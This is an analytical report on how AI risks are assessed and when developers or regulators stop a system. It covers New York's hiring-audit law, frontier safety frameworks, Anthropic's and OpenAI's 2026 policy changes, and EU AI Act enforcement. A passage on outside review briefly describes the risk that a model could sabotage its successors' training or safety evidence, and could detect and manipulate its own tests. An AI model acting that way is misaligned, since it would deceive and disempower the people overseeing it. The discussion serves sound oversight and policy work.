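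The law requires an employer to stop using a tool that nobody has audited, but this is the wrong trigger for a stop rule. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity. An employer may therefore keep using the tool however bad the result, unless other discrimination law prevents it. The audits also cover only race and sex, so they would never show a gap between disabled and other applicants.

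For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The study does not show that the other 95% broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it weighs heavily enough in the hiring decision. Employers judge this themselves, so two companies could use identical software and reach opposite conclusions. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that the law does not cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. The study's title refers to outsiders' inability to tell compliance from non-compliance.

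Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A published audit that reveals a disparity could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, then examined the audit reports employers had published. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the period up to November 2024. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40% of women and 50% of men advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test.

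In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study had found that nearly all ratios were above that level. Both results can be true because an audit contains many ratios, and it counts toward the 53% if just one is low. The newer sample is also larger. Neither sample includes employers that kept their results private, so the results across all employers could be worse.

Missing data make even the published figures unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between these limits:

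selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and half of the men, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 are women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected. Their impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% did.

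One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor said a tool had failed.

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. The post also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know that an employer used it.

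The city has a similar problem with its own systems. A state audit in 2026 examined the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that number does not show how many tools the agencies left out.

This evidence is a limited test of self-assessment, because independent auditors calculated the ratios and employers judged only whether the law applied to them. None of these studies compared a company's private rating of residual risk with an outsider's rating of the same system. But outsiders in New York could not check employers' decisions that the law did not apply, and such decisions are easier to check than a judgement that a risk is acceptable.

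### What a written self-assessment is worth

One argument for self-assessment is that the engineers who built the hiring software know which data they used, which fixes they tried and where the software still fails. An outside assessor has to get this information from them, and one with poor access can do a worse job than an honest insider. New York's independent auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, partly because the employers who hired them often leased the tools from vendors and had no access to the underlying system.

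Insiders can also act sooner than auditors, who usually arrive once the company has a product to sell. A project manager can raise a problem at the design stage, when the idea is still easy to abandon. Floridi and colleagues want teams to define success before they write any software, because managers under pressure are tempted to rationalise a poor result afterwards.

The other argument is that a written answer creates a record. The capAI protocol is confidential, but a company may have to disclose it in a legal dispute, much like its accounts. In the Australian Capital Territory, members of the public may be able to obtain an agency's answers under freedom of information law. Suppose the hiring project's manager confirms that the team has "addressed" the risk to disabled applicants, but the attached test results show a gap three times the company's limit. A rejected applicant's lawyer who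 obtained these records could show what the company knew, when it knew it and who signed. Without the checklist, the company could more easily claim that nobody had noticed the gap.

A manager who expects a court to read the form also has a reason to write less, and may choose vaguer words or avoid a test that would produce an unfavorable result. *Null Compliance* describes this incentive as deliberate ignorance. A form can partly counter it by requiring specific evidence, such as error rates for each group, so that missing evidence is visible.

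Records also need to be preserved. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep earlier versions.

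## What frontier AI developers have committed to

The companies that build the most capable AI models also assess the risks of those models, but many have published in advance what results would make them stop. These conditions appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The policies began as voluntary promises, and European and Californian law now attaches consequences to some of them. One leading developer had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, but has withdrawn that promise.

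### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, specifies the safeguards such a model needs, and describes what it will do if it cannot provide them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

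Biological weapons are the usual example. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for such models include classifiers, separate AI programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If testers kept getting past the classifiers and nobody could find a fix, the developer would be in the same position as the hiring company with the biased software, and would need a stop clause to determine what it does next.

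Developers set thresholds for capabilities because they cannot estimate some risks, such as a chatbot causing an epidemic, by counting past cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) pairs each capability threshold with a threshold for how well safeguards must work. When a model reaches the capability threshold, its safeguards must meet theirs, and the developer should be able to show that the two thresholds together keep residual risk below the most it will tolerate. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, fewer than 1% of attempts to trick it into doing so may succeed. If the developer cannot get below 1%, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

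OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This requirement goes further than the AI Act, which exempts most development work. It makes sense for models that could do damage before release, for instance if someone stole one. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

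Capabilities turned out to be harder to measure than the first frameworks assumed. In announcing version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company adopted the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty. If developers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor basis for a decision as consequential as stopping.

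In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) suggest that developers decide at every major stage or investment whether to proceed. They also apply NIST's instruction to stop when risk is unacceptable, using it for general-purpose AI and foundation models.

### The Seoul commitments

The most explicit promise to stop is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and others joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

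Signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They may develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's copy of the text.

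The companies explicitly committed to stop both development and release if mitigations cannot reduce the risk enough. The commitment therefore directly addresses a provider that has run out of measures. Article 9 of the AI Act has no such explicit statement, so lawyers have to infer a requirement to stop.

The commitment is voluntary, however. Each signatory sets its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether its own model would exceed it. It may also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, so it could raise its threshold just before a model reached it, much as the hiring company could raise its limit from one percentage point to four.

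Each signatory also promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from 12 companies and named six signatories that had not published one, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that providers can sign to demonstrate compliance. Signatories make a similar promise under its safety and security chapter, which requires them to write a framework, submit it to the Commission's AI Office and follow it.

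The signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable in several steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk it defines measurable tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.
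3. It explains how the tiers separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and justifies this.
4. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin, in case its tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
5. It judges each risk and the overall risk.

The signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A signatory with no safeguards left to add would fail every new assessment and could never go ahead. The same duties apply if the signatory can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, which should lead it to act before a dangerous capability appears.

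This closes the gap in the assessment loop for the most capable models, but the signatory still sets the limit. It writes its own tiers, just as a provider following the draft European standard would write its own criteria, although here the AI Office receives the justification and can question it. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

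### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own framework for catastrophic risk. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.

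If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance. A company may change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a stop clause. If a developer writes one, the law can make it enforceable, but only as firmly as it is worded. The attorney general can test a company's conduct against a statement that it "will halt" development, but hardly at all against a statement that it "may consider" halting. Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

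Developers can also write one document to comply with the law and keep a separate, more ambitious one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May with its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI described its *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The law most clearly applies to the compliance documents, and it is less certain that a company could be fined for abandoning a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

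### How firm the stop clauses are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard.

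Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so part of the shortfall is hard to attribute to the field being new.

One criterion is whether the developer will pause development if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required standard. Four companies scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

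| Developer | Commitment when safeguards fall short | Weakness that Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halts further development at the Critical threshold | No rule on taking a released model out of use |
| Anthropic (2025 policy, since replaced) | Pauses training of more capable models; removes released models as a last resort | Softer wording for decisions about deployment |
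| Meta | Stops development if mitigations fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" the system | Optional, and only for risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" recur in the frameworks exactly where a commitment would be most burdensome. Stelling and colleagues gave these phrases lower scores because an outsider cannot use them to predict what the company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. They accept that companies may have a practical reason for such wording because the technology is uncertain.

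The companies did much better on describing how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. But few frameworks commit the company not to proceed when the safeguards fail.

Even a firm stop clause needs a measurable trigger, and the frameworks are weakest at defining one. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a usable number for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users may get past them.

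A company can drop capability thresholds after publishing them, as xAI did with the specific thresholds in its draft framework. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capability. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not show that the test results caused the change, but outsiders cannot rule this out.

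These scores are based on documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and a careless one that writes well scores better than it should. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A framework can also earn marks for a threshold that is far too high, because the criteria cover whether a commitment exists but not how good it is.

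The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the results, but the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a criterion is not sharp. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project that rated wider safety practices gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. The findings about wording are more reliable than the rankings, since anyone can check the quotations against the frameworks.

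### Anthropic's 2026 revision

The highest-scoring framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has changed since Stelling and colleagues assessed it. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

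Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that the risks were serious. Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth first. And a single company might find it impossible to build the safeguards for more powerful models. On the last point, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them,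 but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. The commitment covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

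| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that its risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
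| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's own list does not include the last row, but that row follows from the others and describes the situation the company considers likely enough to prepare for. The first commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, and the second only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

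Later versions softened this impression but did not restore the promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its list does not cover. But any company is free to pause, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken a promise to strongly consider it.

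The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regard Anthropic's removal of its stop clause as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Anthropic did announce the change openly and before reaching the capability levels concerned, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it later. But a stop clause is meant for cases where the necessary safeguards turn out to be impossible, and Anthropic gave the growing prospect of such a case as a reason for removing it.

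Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which has no exception for cases where rivals are careless. Signatories may change their approaches if they explain why, as Anthropic did. They may also consider "other relevant risk factors" when they define thresholds, and these could perhaps include what competitors do. On a plain reading, though, a company that goes ahead above its threshold because others would do so anyway is not keeping its Seoul commitment.

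### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In August of the same year, OpenAI paused some of its training. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September that the company would not release a finished model. OpenAI has since been adding controls over training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

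A fast off switch solves a practical problem that most frameworks ignore, but somebody still has to decide to use it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went some way towards a rule for that decision. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

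A developer that must make a safety case has to stop if it cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, because it cannot argue that the model is acceptably safe. An if-then rule would let it carry on. Safety cases would therefore suit Anthropic's zone of ambiguity well. But OpenAI calls full safety cases something to build towards and is still working on a framework for them.

The thresholds are also changing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

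### The argument about rivals

Several developers' safeguards can depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe can have the same effect, because a model no longer meets that condition once another model has the same ability.

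The case for these clauses is that society cares about the total risk from all developers. Suppose that a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless rival's has a 4% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.96) = 4.96%

If the careful company pauses, the total risk falls only to 4%. Customers, investors and researchers could also move to the rival, which might then develop stronger models sooner, and the careful company would lose much of its influence over safety research and regulation. If these changes pushed the rival's risk above 4.96%, the total risk would be higher than before the pause.

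How well this works depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model and will choose the least protected. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available, one developer's pause prevents almost nothing. But when the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, each additional model adds its own chance of disaster, which a rival's recklessness does not reduce. The best argument for a clause that covers both kinds of risk therefore supports it only for misuse.

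The calculation also assumes that the company making it is the careful one. Suppose instead that two companies each run a 4% risk and each regards the other as careless. The total risk is then 7.84%. It would fall to 4% if one paused and to zero if both did. But each expects that if it paused, the other would race ahead, so both keep running a risk they consider too high. The same reasoning would keep any number of developers from pausing.

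Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses letting a developer relax safeguards in response to competitors tie those safeguards to industry practice instead of the absolute level of risk, and could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Google's decision in 2023 to "recalibrate" its tolerance for AI risk in response to OpenAI suggests that the worry is realistic. OpenAI's clause guards against this somewhat by allowing the company to relax a safeguard only if it acknowledges this publicly, finds that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remains better protected than the competitor. But OpenAI still has to judge the competitor's safeguards largely from the outside, and it would profit from finding them weak.

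Anthropic's policy has different checks. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks other models already pose. Anthropic could therefore officially find a risk to be high, have no way to reduce it, and still go ahead because others would. The AI Act and the Seoul commitments, by contrast, tie the decision to stop to the verdict on the risk.

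The argument about rivals is a good reason to want rules that bind every developer, and Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should ideally decide whose safety arguments are adequate. But the argument is a much weaker reason for calling a risk acceptable. A provider of hiring software could not defend a gap of three percentage points by showing that a competitor's gap was five, because the disabled applicants its software wrongly rejects would be no better off.

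### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Without a fixed rule for stopping, safety depends largely on whether a developer's own account of its risk is right. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. In August 2026, Anthropic cited one such report, which was 186 pages long, to argue that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

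The risk of sabotage by the model is especially hard to judge this way. A model that an AI company's staff use heavily could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely.

Anthropic expects that this argument may at first rest mostly on what models cannot do. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and the developer then needs evidence from monitoring and behavioral tests. But Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, so good test results could become less reliable as the company comes to depend on them more.

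Outside reviewers could challenge Anthropic's reasoning. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive the report redacted only where the law or the company's legal rights require it. They assess whether the evidence is sufficient and the analysis sound, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 in February, it said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running trials.

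Anthropic's current policy requires it to commission a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or when the Trust requests one. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot halt the company's plans. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the company's assessment is adequate and whether its plans go ahead.

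## What authorities can order

Public authorities have stronger powers than the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. Once an AI system is on the EU market, a national authority can order its provider to fix it, stop supplying it or take it out of use. The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models. These powers matter most when a provider has judged its system's residual risk acceptable, because they let a body with no commercial interest in the system reach a different conclusion.

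### One unsafe system after release

Suppose the company with the emergency-call software starts selling it in March 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. The company knows about the danger to seriously ill children and has told call centres to have a second handler check every call about a child. It has judged the remaining risk acceptable and signed the declaration of conformity. On a busy night in June, nobody makes the second check on a call about a baby with meningitis, and the baby dies.

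The provider is supposed to act first by correcting, withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system that does not comply. The European Commission's *Article 20* also requires the provider to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the provider learns that the system poses a risk, it must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authorities.

The duty to correct or withdraw depends heavily on the provider's opinion of its own product. A company that has judged the residual risk acceptable believes its software complies and sees nothing to correct. The words "have reason to consider" set a more objective standard, and an authority could argue later that the baby's death gave the company such a reason. Until then, the software stays in use unless the call centres suspend it themselves.

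A provider must report a serious incident even if it thinks its system complies. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

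Incident reports work less well for hiring software. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination, counts as a serious incident. But a wrongful rejection looks much like any other, and the breach may be visible only in statistics that nobody has collected. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's threshold for a "serious" incident as vague. The European Commission had until August 2025 to issue guidance, and published a draft for comment that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

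In the emergency-call case, the report should lead to an evaluation, because the European Commission's *Article 79* requires an authority to evaluate any AI system it has sufficient reason to believe presents a risk. The authority checks the system against every applicable requirement in the Act, including Article 9(5), so it can reject the provider's judgement that the residual risk was acceptable. If it finds a breach, it must order the provider to bring the software into compliance, withdraw it or recall it.

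The company has a right to respond before the authority acts. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general EU law on policing products, gives it at least 10 working days to do so. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act at once and hear the company afterwards.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider reports the death | 10 days after it or the deployer becomes aware |
| Authority takes appropriate first measures | 7 days after the report |
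| Authority evaluates the system | None |
| Provider responds to the planned order | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Provider corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter period |
| Authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system itself if the provider has not done enough | None |
| Other countries' authorities or the European Commission object | 3 months after notification of the national measure; 30 days for prohibited practices |
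| European Commission settles an objection | 6 months after the same notification; 60 days for prohibited practices |

If the authority did not treat the case as urgent, the software could stay on sale for five weeks after the evaluation ended, during the response and correction periods. The evaluation itself could take much longer, because the authority has to understand a complicated system and has no deadline.

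A national ban takes effect provisionally, without waiting for other countries to agree. If nobody objects within three months, the ban stands and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the European Commission decides whether the ban was justified. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, every member state must restrict the system if the ban was justified; otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it. If shortcomings in a harmonised standard caused the problem, the Commission must also start a review of that standard. A provider could therefore follow the future standard on risk management and still have its product banned because the standard was flawed.

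The authority can also fine the company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which reproduces Article 99 as amended, a provider that breaches its main obligations faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching its main obligations, and a small one with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Losing the product would probably hurt the small company far more than the fine.

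When setting a fine, authorities consider how many people were affected, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported the breach itself. Internal test results could count against the company. Article 99's list of fines does not mention incident reporting, so each country has to set its own penalty for a provider that conceals an incident.

### When a system complies but is still dangerous

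Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the emergency-software company could have to take its product off the market even if it showed that it complied with the Act, perhaps by following a harmonised standard and meeting its own written criteria for acceptable risk. If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the operator to take "all appropriate measures" to ensure that the system no longer presents that risk.

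Article 82 does not mention withdrawal or recall, but it can be read to allow both. If no change to the software removes the risk, only taking it off the market will. The product surveillance law also supports this reading, because it lets authorities prohibit, withdraw or recall a product when "the non-compliance or the risk persists", so a persistent risk is enough without a breach. A provider could still argue that the legislature left withdrawal and recall out of Article 82 deliberately, since Article 79 names both.

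Articles 79 and 82 use the same law's definition of risk. A product presents a risk if it could harm a protected interest to a degree that "goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose or its normal or foreseeable use. Authorities therefore judge acceptability for themselves. Even if the hiring company raised its own limit, an authority could still find a gap of three percentage points too large.

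The European Union has a rule for stopping dangerous products that is much more explicit than anything in Article 9 of the AI Act. If a product presents a serious risk that no other effective means can eliminate, authorities must ensure that it is withdrawn or recalled, or that its supply is banned. A risk is serious if its probability and severity together call for rapid intervention. Authorities may not classify a risk as serious merely because a safer version is feasible or a competitor sells one. The rule applies even if the provider has tried everything to reduce the risk, so passing a test of effort such as ALARP does not keep the product on the market.

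A warning may be enough in milder cases, but only if the product is dangerous in certain conditions or to certain users. Software that misjudges only calls about children could meet this requirement. An authority would still have to decide whether a warning removes the risk. In the example, the baby died after the call centre had received a warning.

Article 82 also covers risks that nobody can reduce, such as a government's abuse of border-screening software. An authority could act on that risk even if a court decided that Article 9(3) excludes it, because Article 82 has no such exclusion.

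Companies can reasonably object that this power lets an official with a lower tolerance for risk take a product off the market even after its provider has met every requirement and paid for an assessment. Articles 9 and 82 set no numerical limit that would let the company predict the result. The strongest argument for the power is that legislators cannot foresee every danger when they write the requirements, and that for most listed uses nobody outside the company has checked the system before release. The authority must also consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights, and the European Commission must evaluate every measure taken under Article 82, even if no country objects. Publishing examples of risks that authorities consider unacceptable would make the power fairer without weakening it.

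### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The European Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

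The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a "request", even though the word sounds weaker than "order". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and a start date of 2 August 2026 for these powers, a year after the providers' duties began. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions about compliance and may use its formal powers if the discussions are not sufficient. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case.

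This approach could fix problems faster than a legal dispute, and the AI Office learns a lot from companies that cooperate. But outsiders may not hear about a dangerous model until the discussions have failed. If a developer's safeguards cannot meet its own threshold, more discussion would only delay the decision to restrict the model.

The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole authority for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a developer such as OpenAI sold hiring software built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and national authorities would supervise the employers who used the software. National authorities still supervise medical devices, critical infrastructure and some police and court systems.

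The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises. According to the European Union's amending regulation, it can inspect premises, demand access to a system and explanations of how it works, and order a withdrawal or recall. It can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision, including the reporting duty missing from Article 99's list. A company that ignores an order can also face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must share its preliminary findings with a company before deciding against it, and must publish its final decisions.

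National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system, but they may wait up to four months to learn whether the Office intends to act, which is a long time if the system is already harming people.

None of these powers clearly lets anyone stop a company from training a model. Article 93 allows restrictions on supply, and its measures against systemic risk might reach some development work, but it does not mention halting training. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that governments should have the power to block risky training. A US bill introduced in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go further and pause advanced AI development altogether, but it has not become law. A power to stop training would apply while a developer can still keep a dangerous model from being stolen or copied,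 a period that rules about supply do not cover.

### The record in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly announced the withdrawal or recall of an AI system under the Act. This is weak evidence about whether authorities are willing to act, because most of the rules they would enforce do not apply yet.

| Rule | Applies from | What the lack of orders could show |
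|---|---|---|
| Original eight prohibitions | February 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Possibly a lack of action, though over only four months |
| Bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Nothing yet |
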